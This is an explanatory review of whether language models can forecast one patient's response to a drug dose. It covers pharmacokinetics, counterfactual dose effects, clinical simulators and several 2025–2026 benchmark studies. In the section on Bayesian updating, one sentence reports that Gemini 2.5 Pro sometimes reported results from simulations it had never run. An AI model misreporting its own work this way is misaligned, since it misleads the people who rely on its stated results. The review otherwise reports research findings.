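# Can language models predict how one patient will respond to one drug dose, and do simulators help?

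## What does it take to predict one patient's response to one dose?

Predicting an individual drug response means estimating what a stated dose will do to one particular patient within a stated time. A large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text) can easily state that vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. But a doctor also needs to know how much this dose will change this patient's blood pressure by a particular time, which no textbook contains. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, start from the problem that a language model can have the general rule right and still misjudge the size of the effect in a given person over the coming hours. A small but growing number of studies have tested whether language models can make these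 predictions, either alone or by consulting an external program that predicts the patient's response. Almost all of them rely on old hospital records or simulated patients.

Sepsis is a useful first case because doctors adjust its treatment hour by hour. It is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. In septic shock, blood pressure falls so low that patients need vasopressors. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), an international guideline panel, recommends an initial target for mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, of 65 mmHg in septic shock, or 60–65 for patients aged 65 and over. Blood lactate, a product of metabolism, tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen, but *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* notes that it can rise for other reasons too. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment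 (SOFA) score grades six organ systems from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning worse function. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* describes a recent revision that keeps the six systems and the scale but changes some thresholds.

Norepinephrine is the guideline's first-choice vasopressor, and bedside measurements show that its dose only loosely determines its effect. Fage, Moretto and colleagues (2023), in *Effect on capillary refill time of volume expansion*, observed 36 patients with septic shock in a French intensive care unit while their doctors raised the infusion from a median of 0.23 to a median of 0.42 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Median MAP rose from 66 to 85 mmHg. It rose by at least 15% in 28 patients, with the middle half of those rises between 20% and 47%, and by less than 15% in the other eight. Some of this spread arose because the doctors raised the dose by different amounts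 in different patients. Moretto, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Norepinephrine dose variation related effects on mean arterial pressure*, accounted for this by dividing the largest change in pressure by the change in dose for each of 86 dose changes in 29 patients. They too describe the response as highly variable.

Doctors cope by titrating, which means changing the dose, watching the monitor and changing the dose again until MAP is within about 5 mmHg of the target. They rely on experience to decide how big each change should be because, according to *Mechanism based pharmacodynamic model for the hemodynamic effects of norepinephrine*, nobody has quantified norepinephrine's dose-response relationship well. Titration works here because the drug acts almost at once. In the 29 patients of *Design of a pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic model*, the median time from injection to peak effect on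 MAP was 74 seconds. Titration is a much poorer substitute for a forecast when a drug takes a day to build up, or when the outcome that matters is tomorrow's kidney function.

### Four tasks that look alike

Papers and headlines about "predicting treatment response" can refer to any of four tasks, and success at one says little about the next.

| Task | Example | What can settle the answer |
|---|---|---|
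| Recalling a drug fact | Does norepinephrine raise blood pressure? | A textbook |
| Forecasting an outcome under usual care | What will this patient's MAP be in four hours? | The patient's record, four hours later |
| Forecasting under a stated dose (action-conditioned prediction) | What will it be in four hours on 0.3 micrograms per kilogram per minute? | The record, if the patient received that dose |
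| Comparing two doses in the same patient | How much higher will it be on 0.3 than on 0.2? | No single record, because the patient received only one of them |

A forecast under usual care has the form P(next state | current state), the probability of each possible next condition given the present one. The formula doesn't include treatment, but treatment has shaped every record the forecast is based on. In *Medical world models in healthcare*, a review of programs that simulate patients, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) warn against reading such a forecast as the untreated course of the disease. For a patient whose MAP is 58, a prediction of 68 in four hours may be sound because the staff will almost certainly raise the norepinephrine. It would be dangerous to conclude from it that the patient would recover without more of the drug.

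Action-conditioned prediction includes the treatment in the formula, as P(next state | current state, action). Running the predictor once with each of two doses and subtracting the results may not give the effect of changing the dose. In old records, the patients who received 0.3 were different people from those who received 0.2, so the predicted difference may partly reflect differences between the patients. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories*, warn that a model can predict the recorded outcomes very well while its estimates of treatment effects are systematically wrong. High accuracy on the doses doctors actually gave therefore doesn't show that the model can compare two doses correctly.

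### From dose to concentration to effect

A patient's response to a dose depends on two processes, both of which vary from person to person. Pharmacokinetics is how the body absorbs the drug, distributes it through the tissues and removes it, which determines the drug's concentration. Pharmacodynamics is how the drug affects the body at a given concentration.

When a drug runs into a vein at a constant rate, its concentration climbs until the body removes the drug as fast as the pump delivers it. The amount leaving per hour is the concentration multiplied by the clearance, which is the volume of blood or plasma freed of the drug per unit of time. Setting the inflow equal to the outflow gives

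steady-state concentration = infusion rate / clearance

Steady-state concentration is the dose rate divided by clearance, so at the same dose rate, a patient with half the clearance reaches twice the concentration. In an invented example, patients A and B both receive 100 mg/h of a drug. A has a clearance of 5 L/h and settles at 20 mg/L. B, whose kidneys perhaps work less well, has a clearance of 2.5 L/h and settles at 40 mg/L.

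The two patients also reach their plateaus at different speeds. The half-life of a drug is 0.693 × volume / clearance, where the volume is the apparent amount of fluid through which the drug spreads. With a volume of 35 L in both patients, the half-life is about 4.9 hours in A and 9.7 hours in B. The concentration reaches half of its final level after one half-life and three quarters after two. A is therefore near the plateau after a day, while B needs about two days. This makes the difference between them easy to miss at first. Four hours into the infusion, A is at 8.7 mg/L and B is at 9.9 mg/L, but by 24 hours A is at 19 mg/L and B is at 33 mg/L.

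Whether a twofold difference matters depends on the drug. *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) reviews medicines such as warfarin, digoxin, lithium and tacrolimus, for which a small change in dose or blood level can mean failed treatment or serious harm. One criterion in US regulations places a drug in this class if its lowest toxic concentration is less than twice its lowest effective one. If the drug in the example met that criterion and 20 mg/L was just enough to work, A would be well treated and B would be poisoned. This is one reason dosing software revises its estimate of a patient's clearance once a measured blood level comes back.

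Concentration is still only half of the matter. The usual description of the other half is the Emax curve:

effect = Emax × concentration / (EC50 + concentration)

Emax is the largest effect the drug can produce, and EC50 is the concentration that produces half of it. The curve rises quickly at low concentrations and then flattens, so each further increase adds less effect. If two more invented patients, C and D, both have a concentration of 20 mg/L, C, with an EC50 of 10 mg/L, gets two thirds of the maximum effect, and D, with an EC50 of 40 mg/L, gets one third. Doubling the concentration raises the effect to 80% of the maximum in C and 50% in D. Their maximum effects may also differ, and even a perfect prediction of the concentration would not reveal any of these differences.

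*Design of a pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic model* applies the scheme to norepinephrine. After a single injection, MAP rose by 24% (15–31%) in its 29 patients. An Emax curve fitted the pressure readings better than a Windkessel model, which treats the arteries as an elastic reservoir draining through a resistance. The fitted parameters were correlated with age, height, weight, smoking history and high blood pressure. A doctor can look all of those up, and they narrow the estimate for a new patient but don't determine it. Results from surgical patients or volunteers are also weak evidence of how the same parameters behave when sepsis is changing the blood vessels by the hour.

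### Simulators and policies

A simulator is any external program that takes a patient's state and a proposed treatment and returns a predicted response. Its general form is

(state, action) → probability distribution over next states

The state describes the patient's current condition, and the action is the treatment. In the sepsis simulator of Wu and colleagues, the state consists of 42 clinical variables, each step lasts four hours, and an action is one of 25 combinations of five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of vasopressor. The output is a distribution because two patients with identical records can differ in ways the records don't capture. Fan and colleagues argue that a simulator should report that spread, not just an average. Feeding each predicted state back in as the next starting point simulates a whole course of treatment, but errors accumulate with each step.

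Simulators differ mainly in where the rule for the next state comes from. A mechanistic model uses equations for how the body handles and reacts to a drug, like the two above, with a few quantities such as clearance and EC50 to estimate for each patient. The equations can predict the response even to a dose that nobody in the data received, and a pharmacologist can inspect each one. But the predictions are wrong where the equations are wrong, and the available measurements may not be enough to tell one set of quantities from another. A clinical world model instead learns the rule from patient records, usually with a neural network. It can use dozens of measurements for which nobody has a good equation, but it also learns the treatment habits of the hospitals that kept the records, and it has little data on doses that doctors there seldom gave. Some groups build hybrids, in which equations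 constrain a learned model. Clinical world models are still new. Fan and colleagues screened 1,455 records of medical studies and counted 14 that met their strict definition of a medical world model. Most of the field's work was retrospective, limited to one task or preclinical.

A policy is a rule that maps a patient's state to a treatment. A clinician, a program or a language model can follow one, but a simulator does not choose treatments. For example, "Raise the norepinephrine when MAP drops below 60 and lower it when MAP passes 70" is a policy that a nurse could carry out without predicting the patient's blood pressure. Sensible prescribing is therefore weak evidence of an ability to predict, and a good predictor may still prescribe badly if it aims for the wrong outcome. Feng and colleagues treat evaluating a policy as a separate task from both forecasting a patient's course and comparing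 treatments.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same patient under a treatment that the patient did not receive. Suppose a doctor raises norepinephrine from 0.2 to 0.3 micrograms per kilogram per minute at noon, and at four o'clock MAP is 74. The effect of the increase is 74 minus what MAP would have been at four o'clock on 0.2. Nobody can measure that second value. Returning to 0.2 and measuring MAP at eight would not supply it, because by then the infection, the fluids and the afternoon's higher dose have all changed the patient. Feng and colleagues note that a patient has, in principle, a complete course of illness for every possible sequence of treatments, but the data contain only the course that followed the treatment actually given. A larger hospital database does not fill this gap, because each added patient also has only one recorded course.

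Under restricted conditions, researchers can approximately compare how one person responds to different doses. *Mechanism based pharmacodynamic model for the hemodynamic effects of norepinephrine* describes a crossover study in which 36 healthy volunteers each received the drug at five increasing rates. The comparison is fair to the extent that a volunteer's condition stays much the same from the first dose to the fifth, an assumption that fails within hours in septic shock.

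Elsewhere, the missing outcome has to come from other people or from a model. Using outcomes from similar patients who received the lower dose can mislead because sicker patients get more treatment, a problem called confounding by indication. Simulated patients avoid this problem because a researcher can run the same one twice from the same starting point, with a different dose each time. The difference between the two results is known exactly, but it depends on the simulator's equations and may not match the difference in a real patient.

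## How well do language models forecast a response or choose a dose?

In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested how well language models forecast measurements in old hospital records, and another group asked chatbots to recommend doses for invented patients. In the study that made the comparison, off-the-shelf models forecast about as well as simply assuming that nothing would change. Further training on patient records improved the forecasts. The recommended doses varied widely between chatbots and between repeated answers from the same chatbot. None of these studies directly measured whether a model can predict the effect of changing a dose, because the forecasts could only be checked against what happened on the treatment each patient received.

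### Potassium and sodium after a known dose

*APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models forecast a patient's response to a stated dose of two routine treatments. Its patients come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymized records from one Boston hospital, which the other forecasting studies discussed here also use. Of these patients, 1,622 received potassium through a vein and 1,187 received concentrated saline, which raises sodium, all outside intensive care. Both treatments have established guidelines and what the paper calls "reasonably predictable treatment response curves", so their effects should be easier to forecast than those of most drugs.

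For each patient, the prompt listed diagnoses, recent measurements and drugs, the latest potassium or sodium value, the dose and the infusion rate. It also named the features that matter most according to UpToDate, a clinical reference work. The model had to predict a single number, the patient's potassium or sodium three hours after the infusion. The researchers ran five models released in 2024 or early 2025: OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

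To score the forecasts, they sorted predicted and measured values into categories and calculated a weighted F1 score. For each category, an F1 score combines the share of the model's predictions of that category that are correct with the share of patients in that category that the model identifies. Common categories count for more in the weighted score, and a perfect score is 1. Each range below covers three overlapping groups: women, patients without a particular complicating disease, and patients on lower doses.

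| Model | F1 for potassium | F1 for sodium |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.866–0.885 | 0.776–0.804 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.858–0.879 | 0.749–0.780 |
| o1 | 0.856–0.878 | 0.758–0.772 |
| o3-mini | 0.854–0.876 | 0.738–0.768 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.787–0.809 | 0.774–0.809 |

The categories behind these high scores are very wide. For potassium, the boundaries are 3.2, 5 and 6 milliequivalents per liter (mEq/L), while the normal range in the same paper is 3.5 to 4.5. If a patient at 3.4 receives 40 mEq of potassium and then measures 4.0, a prediction of 3.4 (no effect) and a prediction of 4.8 both get full credit. For sodium, each middle category spans 17 mEq/L.

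When categories are wide, always guessing the most common answer can also score well. If 90% of patients ended up between 3.2 and 5 (an invented figure), a program that always answered "4" would score about 0.85 without reading any records. A more useful baseline is a forecaster that repeats the latest value, which the prompt already supplies. Mandyam and colleagues do not report this baseline, so their scores don't show how much the models' medical knowledge contributed.

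The paper also gives no separate forecasting score for the patients for whom a forecast would be most useful, such as those with kidney disease. The kidneys remove potassium from the body, so kidney disease is an obvious reason for two patients to respond differently to the same dose. One of the three potassium groups excludes patients who have it.

### Do the models beat assuming no change?

In *Large language models forecast patient health trajectories enabling digital twins* (2025), Makarov, Bordukova and colleagues built a forecaster called DT-GPT by fine-tuning the biomedical language model BioMistral-7B, or training it further on examples of the task. They compared it with 14 other forecasters, including a baseline that simply copies the last observed value forward. The forecasts covered the next 24 hours of breathing rate, oxygen saturation and magnesium in intensive care, up to 13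 weeks of blood tests after the start of a lung-cancer treatment, and two years of cognitive scores in Alzheimer's disease.

Without fine-tuning, the language models did not consistently beat copying. Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, had a smaller average error than copying on four of the 12 variables and a larger one on the other eight. The original BioMistral-7B did worse than copying on all 12. LLMTime, which gives a language model one series of measurements at a time, did better than copying on six, tied on two and did worse on four. Neither Qwen3-32B nor BioMistral-7B was among the strongest models even in 2025, so these results are weak evidence about what the best models can do.

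Fine-tuning made a large difference. DT-GPT beat copying on every variable, and in intensive care its average error was 0.59 standard deviations, against 0.73 for copying and 0.74 for Qwen3-32B. But its errors were only 3.4% smaller in lung cancer and 1.3% smaller in intensive care than those of LightGBM, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Convenience may be a stronger reason than accuracy to use a language model, since DT-GPT can work directly from incomplete records with misspellings, which most conventional methods can't do.

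The averages also obscure a weakness in predicting the events doctors most need to foresee. DT-GPT predicted fairly well which lung-cancer patients would become mildly anemic, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.793, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For dangerously low hemoglobin, which occurred in 1.2% of cases, the AUC was 0.506. For high white-cell counts it was 0.578, lower than the 0.616 from copying the last value. Makarov and colleagues also removed the most extreme target values before scoring and trimmed others, so the average errors carry little information about dramatic responses.

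Part of the problem is that the final forecast is the average of 30 separate ones, which tends to flatten sharp rises and falls. Some of the 30 did capture such changes. Picking the best forecast for each lung-cancer patient would have reduced the error by 26%, but researchers can't tell which is best until they have the patient's result.

### Following a whole admission

Forecasting gets harder when a model has to build on its own earlier predictions. In *EHRWorld*, Mu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models work through entire hospital admissions. At each step, the model received the doctors' actual orders, including drugs, and predicted the results of any tests. Its predictions, rather than the real results, were then added to the history for the next step.

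The test set contained 579 MIMIC-IV admissions with about 84,000 tests and examinations. The researchers ran 16 language models without fine-tuning and three of their own, fine-tuned on nearly 110,000 other admissions. In the table, the label score covers results reported in words, such as the findings of a bacterial culture. EHRWorld-14B is the fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B.

| Model | Values within 10% of the truth | Values within 25% | F1 on labels |
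|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 43.5% | 67.4% | 0.553 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 44.5% | 68.1% | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.3% | 65.9% | 0.285 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical model) | 36.4% | 58.8% | 0.229 |
| EHRWorld-14B | 47.5% | 71.6% | 0.913 |

GPT-5.2 and the model trained on records from the same hospital both missed the 10% mark more than half the time. The trained model led GPT-5.2 by four percentage points on numbers and by much more on labels. Some of the lead on labels may come from having learned how this hospital words its results, which an outside model is unlikely to predict, so not all of the gap should be attributed to better knowledge of disease.

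Errors accumulated when the models had to rely on their own earlier predictions instead of the patient's real history. The share of values within 25% of the truth fell from 78.9% to 67.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 80.6% to 71.6% for EHRWorld-14B, whose lead widened from 1.7 points to 4.2. This matters for simulating a course of treatment, because even two days in four-hour steps requires twelve predictions in a row.

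The setup makes forecasting easier than it would be at the bedside. The patient description includes the diagnoses, and the reasons for them, from the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of the stay. If a patient's kidneys fail on day four, a model forecasting day two may already have been given the diagnosis "acute kidney injury". Presumably all the models received this information, so it probably inflates all their scores but may not change their ranking much.

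Mu and colleagues also scored EHRWorld-14B separately on values that had changed by more than half since the previous step. Its predictions came within 25% of the actual value in 69.7% of these cases. Copying the previous value would never come that close, so this is good evidence that the model does more than repeat old results. It is weaker evidence that the model predicts responses to treatment, because many large changes are returns from an extreme value to an ordinary one, and a model could predict many of those by guessing a near-normal value.

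### Questions about a patient's future

Willems, Butterworth and colleagues (2026), in *Future Querying*, used questions in ordinary language instead of a fixed list of measurements. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write questions about what a note from later in a patient's record reported. They picked an earlier moment as the "present", hid everything after it and put the questions to the models. They discarded questions that the earlier notes already answered. Their real records were radiology reports and discharge summaries from 9,733 MIMIC-IV patients.

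Only two off-the-shelf models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2, got more than half of the answers right on these notes, both narrowly. Four models passed 50% on a second set of patient histories, but those were fictional and generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a good score may partly reflect skill at predicting what a language model would write next.

The questions are open-ended and don't have two equally likely answers, so getting half right is not equivalent to a coin flip. The score also doesn't measure clinical usefulness. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, with refusals counted as wrong, and the earlier notes often made several outcomes plausible. Willems and colleagues say they use the score only to compare models, and they have no human baseline. To save money, they ran three models on only 4% of the real test questions, or roughly 660, so those three scores have a margin of error of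 about four points either way.

Fine-tuning again helped three small models, which gained between 11.7 and 21.5 percentage points on the real notes and reached 43–46%, close to much larger models. Before fine-tuning, two small medical models had scored below their general-purpose counterparts. Willems and colleagues suspect that the medical models' earlier training suited a different kind of task.

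The questions ask about outcomes such as recovery or discharge and do not state a treatment. They therefore test forecasting under usual care.

### Recommending a dose

A model can also recommend a dose without forecasting anything, by recalling what the literature recommends for similar patients. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots' recommendations for patients for whom recall is especially likely to be inadequate. The paper came out in October 2026, but they questioned the chatbots between July and September 2025.

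They wrote cases about three patients: a young woman whose kidneys had stopped producing urine and who needed the antibiotic cefepime, an 11-year-old boy on cefepime while a machine continuously filtered his blood, and a two-year-old on meropenem, another antibiotic, with the filter running at a very high rate. Failing kidneys remove less of these drugs, but the filter removes some of what remains. Too low a dose can leave the infection untreated, while too much cefepime can damage the nervous system. In the prompts, they asked for doses that would keep the drug's concentration above the level needed to stop the bacteria from growing, and above four times that level, throughout the interval between doses.

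Six investigators put each case to the free versions of six chatbots, though two had an institutional subscription to Microsoft Copilot. ChatGPT ran GPT-5 and Gemini ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the models behind Copilot and OpenEvidence, a chatbot built for doctors, were undisclosed. The investigators had agreed beforehand on reference answers, based on the literature and their own experience. A recommendation agreed fully if it matched the reference dose, interval and infusion time, and partially if it matched only the total daily dose. They also compared the answers with Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use.

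| Chatbot | Agreement with the literature | Agreement with Lexicomp | Average variation in daily dose on repeats | Answers with pharmacokinetic equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 72.3% | 50% | 0% |
| Copilot | 69.3% | 69.3% | 126% | 33% |
| Claude | 69.3% | 27.7% | 108% | 56% |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 63.7% | 263% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 41.7% | 469% | 83% |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 5.7% | 248% | 61% |

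The chatbots' average agreement was 63% with the literature but only 47% with Lexicomp. Claude scored 69.3% against the literature and 27.7% against Lexicomp. Experts also disagree about dosing in these patients, so some answers counted as errors may be defensible. Others are hard to defend, such as Copilot twice recommending 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who was producing no urine.

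Variation between repeated answers can be measured without a reference answer. Each investigator gave one chatbot the same three cases three times, in a new browser session each time. The researchers expressed the spread as a percentage of the lowest daily dose, so a range from 200 to 2,000 mg counts as 900%. The largest spread was 1,000%, so the highest dose was eleven times the lowest. At steady state, the highest dose would also produce eleven times the concentration in the same patient, so at most one of the two doses can be right.

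OpenEvidence agreed with the literature most often and was the most consistent. It never used a pharmacokinetic equation, and the papers it cited were always real and relevant. ChatGPT used equations in 83% of its answers and agreed with the literature half the time. Three cases are far too few to establish that calculating makes chatbots worse, although even an answer with sound equations could end in an arithmetic error. The result does suggest that OpenEvidence did best by finding published doses rather than calculating what the drug would do in each patient, an approach that helps little when nobody has published a suitable dose.

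Hambrick and colleagues note that their results reflect one point in time and that paid versions of the chatbots might do better. The answers included advice to measure the drug's level in the blood, a sensible safeguard, 98% of the time, but only 37% acknowledged any uncertainty about the recommendation itself. Because the patients were invented, there was no blood level to compare with the target. The study measures agreement with experts, which is related to predicting a response but can't replace a test of it.

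All of these results come from models available by summer 2026, and most of the models are considerably older. The results don't establish how well models released after that summer would do.

### The effect of a different dose

A doctor who adjusts a dose needs a forecast for a dose that the patient has not yet had. *Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing* (2026) gives the example of tacrolimus, which prevents the rejection of a transplanted kidney. Doctors estimate the patient's exposure to the drug from two or three blood samples taken on the current dose. If exposure is outside the target range, they have to predict what it would be on another dose.

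A program can forecast accurately on the current dose without using the dose in its prediction. Suppose an extra 20 mEq of potassium would raise a patient's level from 3.8 to 4.0. A program that predicts 3.8 at any dose would estimate that the extra potassium has no effect, but its forecast for the higher dose would be off by only 5%. That is within the 10% margin that Mu and colleagues use and in the right category for Mandyam and colleagues.

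The same tolerance is too loose for blood pressure. Ten percent of a mean arterial pressure (MAP) of 70 mmHg is 7 mmHg, but doctors titrate vasopressors to within about 5 mmHg. If the forecasts for two doses can each be off by 7 mmHg in either direction, the predicted difference between them can be off by 14 mmHg, enough to make a beneficial change in dose look harmful.

A model can also get the direction of a dose's effect wrong. Doctors tend to give more potassium to patients who are losing more of it, an example of confounding by indication. A large dose in the record is therefore a sign that the patient's potassium may stay low, and a model that uses this sign will forecast recorded outcomes better. But if someone changes the dose in the prompt from 20 to 40 mEq, the model may predict a lower potassium level when it should predict a higher one.

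When Makarov and colleagues prompted DT-GPT to explain its forecasts, its answers listed the patient's therapy as the most important variable. It also predicted lower hemoglobin for patients on chemotherapy than for those on immunotherapy or targeted drugs, which matches both the records and the known effect of chemotherapy on bone marrow. So the model had learned how these groups differ. But the patients in these groups also differed in ways other than their drugs, which makes it difficult to isolate a drug's effect from records. The match therefore does not establish what would happen to one patient who switched drugs.

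Mandyam and colleagues did ask their models about doses the patients had not received. Their main aim was to improve off-policy evaluation, which uses records of patients treated one way to estimate how well another way of prescribing would have worked. In their hardest test, they used records of patients on low doses to estimate the average result among patients on high doses. The language models predicted what the low-dose patients' potassium or sodium would have been on other doses. Adding these predictions reduced the error in the estimated average by as much as 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium.

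That is some evidence that the predictions for other doses were useful, but it is far from proof that they were accurate for individual patients, because errors can cancel out in an average. The method also starts from a straight-line fit to low-dose patients, which may be very inaccurate at high doses, so adding almost any plausible values there might help.

The scoring is forgiving as well. The researchers did not average potassium levels directly. They first converted each level into a reward, which is 1 inside the normal range and otherwise

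reward = exp(−½ × (distance from the normal range in mEq/L / 2.5)²)

With a normal range of 3.5 to 4.5, a potassium of 3.0 scores 0.98, and a potassium of 6.5, well into the paper's highest category, still scores 0.73. A model could be wrong about a patient's potassium by half a unit with little effect on the score.

The rankings are another reason not to use forecasting accuracy as a measure of how well a model knows dose effects. In all three sodium groups, o3-mini had the lowest forecasting score, yet its predictions for other doses were among the most useful for the sodium estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet forecast potassium best in all three groups, but o1's predictions for other doses helped the potassium estimates most. The differences between the models are small, so this could be partly chance.

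The claim that language models fail at this task also has limited direct support. Wu and colleagues state it most plainly, in their May 2026 sepsis paper, but they support it by citing EHRSHOT, a 2023 benchmark that tests models on health records. In their main text, they do not measure a language model's error in predicting the response to a dose. They do test predictions of death in hospital and of whether a patient will need a vasopressor within 24 hours, but these are outcomes under usual care, and the second depends partly on what the doctors decide. They also compare treatment choices, but this tests policies for choosing treatment rather than predictions of a patient's response. The claim is plausible, especially given the weak forecasts described above, but it is still an inference.

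Reviewers of drug modeling are similarly cautious. *Pharmacometrics in the Age of Large Language Models* places the direct prediction of treatment response among the "more speculative" uses of language models. Its first example is a study of more than 1,200 patients in which GPT-4o-mini predicted survival after lung-cancer surgery better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The model succeeded at forecasting, but the study did not compare different doses of a drug.

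A fairer test would change one thing and check whether the answer changes correctly. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tests 28 models this way on drug safety, using pairs of cases that differ in information about the patient. One of its scores counts a pair only if the model gets both cases right, so a model can't do well on it by giving the usual answer every time. The questions are multiple choice and don't test whether a model can predict the size of a response. Researchers would in practice need simulated patients to test dose effects this way.

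## Why does general clinical knowledge not settle the individual case?

Any predictor, even an expert pharmacologist with unlimited time, would make some of the errors in these forecasts. The record often lacks the fact that sets one patient apart because nobody has yet measured how fast this patient removes the drug, and better reasoning can't supply a missing blood level. Published research mostly describes groups, and hospital records make it hard to separate a treatment's effects from the doctor's reasons for choosing it. Language models also make arithmetic mistakes, which better reasoning can correct, and can answer the same question differently each time.

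### What one blood level adds

A patient's age, weight and kidney tests narrow down the drug's clearance, but a more precise estimate requires a measured drug level. Learning how sensitive the patient is to the drug requires measuring their response.

An invented example shows how much a single level is worth. Suppose that among patients of a certain kind, clearance has a median of 4 L/h, and its natural logarithm follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4. (Pharmacologists use the logarithm because clearance can't be negative and patients tend to differ by proportions.) This is the prior, meaning what a forecaster should believe before seeing any measurement from this patient. At an infusion rate of 100 mg/h, the median steady-state level is 100 / 4 = 25 mg/L, and 95% of such patients will settle between

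25 × e^(−1.96 × 0.4) ≈ 11 mg/L and 25 × e^(1.96 × 0.4) ≈ 55 mg/L

Someone who had read every paper on the drug could not honestly give a narrower range for this patient.

Now a blood test at steady state comes back at 40 mg/L. Taken literally, it means a clearance of 100 / 40 = 2.5 L/h. But laboratories are imprecise and nurses sometimes draw blood at the wrong time, so let the error of the reading be 0.2 on the log scale, or roughly 20%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, here amounts to averaging the two estimates, with each weighted by 1 / (standard deviation)². The prior gets a weight of 1 / 0.4² = 6.25 and the reading a weight of 1 / 0.2² = 25:

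ln(clearance) = (6.25 × ln 4 + 25 × ln 2.5) / (6.25 + 25) ≈ 1.01

That is a clearance of about 2.75 L/h. The standard deviation shrinks to 1 / √31.25, or about 0.18.

| | Before the blood test | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Median clearance | 4 L/h | 2.75 L/h |
| Expected level at 100 mg/h | 25 mg/L | 36 mg/L |
| 95% range for that level | 11–55 mg/L | 26–52 mg/L |
| Infusion rate to aim for 20 mg/L | 80 mg/h | 55 mg/h |

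The new estimate is closer to the reading than to the prior because the reading is more precise. But even with a flawless calculation, the range spans a factor of two, and the test gives no information about the patient's sensitivity to the drug.

Hospitals already use software to predict how an individual patient will respond to a dose. *Evaluation of a Bayesian dosing calculator for vancomycin in pediatric patients* describes one such program, NextDose, whose prior comes from 9,901 patients in 18 studies. NextDose can forecast from characteristics such as age, weight and kidney function alone (an a priori forecast), or from those characteristics plus the patient's measured vancomycin levels (an a posteriori forecast).

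Records from real patients confirm that measuring a patient's drug levels helps predict later ones. *Subgroup-based model selection to improve the prediction of vancomycin concentrations* (Laas, Metsvaht and colleagues, 2025) used records from intensive care patients at an Estonian hospital who received vancomycin, an antibiotic with a narrow margin between too little and too much. In the validation group, forecasts from patient characteristics alone missed the measured level by 28–30% on average. When the researchers used two earlier levels to predict a third, the average error was 19%. The two results don't cover exactly the same treatment episodes, so the size of the improvement is approximate. With the best set of published equations, the first level alone gave better forecasts than the second alone, even though the second was closer in time to the level they were predicting.

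The improvement was much larger in a study of platelets, the blood cells that stop bleeding. Ferrara, Soucail and colleagues (2026), in *APOD*, had a language model propose equations for how a radioactive cancer drug lowers the platelet count, and used conventional software to fit them to one group of patients. The researchers then tested the equations on the records of 19 patients treated later at the same center. With only each patient's treatment schedule as input, the equations explained 6% of the variation in the patients' lowest platelet counts. They explained 84% after the software adjusted them to data from each patient's first treatment cycle, usually about three measurements.

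That jump probably exaggerates the value of observing a response. The unadjusted equations used nothing that doctors knew about the patient beforehand, and the early counts presumably also reflected the patient's starting platelet count, which a doctor would know without giving any drug.

### Do language models make the update correctly?

A language model given the reading of 40 mg/L has to carry out this update, whether or not it writes out the formula. The most direct evidence that it can comes from outside medicine. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds of fictional proteins so that no model could have memorized the answers. Each world had eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the prior probability of each class, the exact distributions of measurements for each class, and the results so far. The model had to give the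 new probability of every class, which the researchers compared with the correct answer from Bayes' rule.

Five open-weight models did badly when they had to answer immediately. The newer ones often picked the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability, and the older ones did no better than guessing. Three of the models had a reasoning mode, and their answers were close to exact when the researchers switched it on. These models set up the problem correctly, and their remaining errors were mostly numerical slips.

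In a harder version, no simple formula gives the answer, so a solver has to estimate it from many random simulations. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this but could not run code, and it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and almost matched the reference answer. This version more closely resembles drug dosing, where software often has to average over hidden quantities in the same way.

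These results make it hard to argue that language models cannot do Bayesian updating at all, but they come from only 40 simulated runs per model, and the prompt supplied everything the calculation needed. A hospital chart does not give the standard deviation of log clearance. The model has to recall or guess the prior and the measurement error, and even a perfect update from a wrong prior gives a wrong answer. In the example above, a model that used a median clearance of 8 L/h would predict a level of 12.5 mg/L before the blood test, half the proper estimate. After the test, it would predict 32 mg/L instead of 36. The measurement corrects most of the error, so faulty recall of the literature does most harm at the first dose, before any level has been measured.

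There is also some evidence that language models still handle probability poorly in medical questions. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, the models answered nearly all multiple-choice questions correctly, but their errors clustered in questions that required Bayesian reasoning or concerned changing science. On the hardest questions, different models often chose the same wrong answer, so agreement between two chatbots is a poor check on whether an answer is correct.

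### Averages over groups

Trials usually report what happened to groups, and very different mixes of individual responses can produce the same averages. Suppose that 60% of patients recover on a drug and 40% on a placebo. The drug may have rescued 20% of patients and harmed nobody, or it may have rescued 60% and harmed the other 40%, who would have recovered without it. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities because each patient received only one of the two treatments.

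An average may also match no individual patient. At the same concentration, the invented patients C and D get two thirds and one third of a drug's maximum effect. Their average is one half, which is wrong for both.

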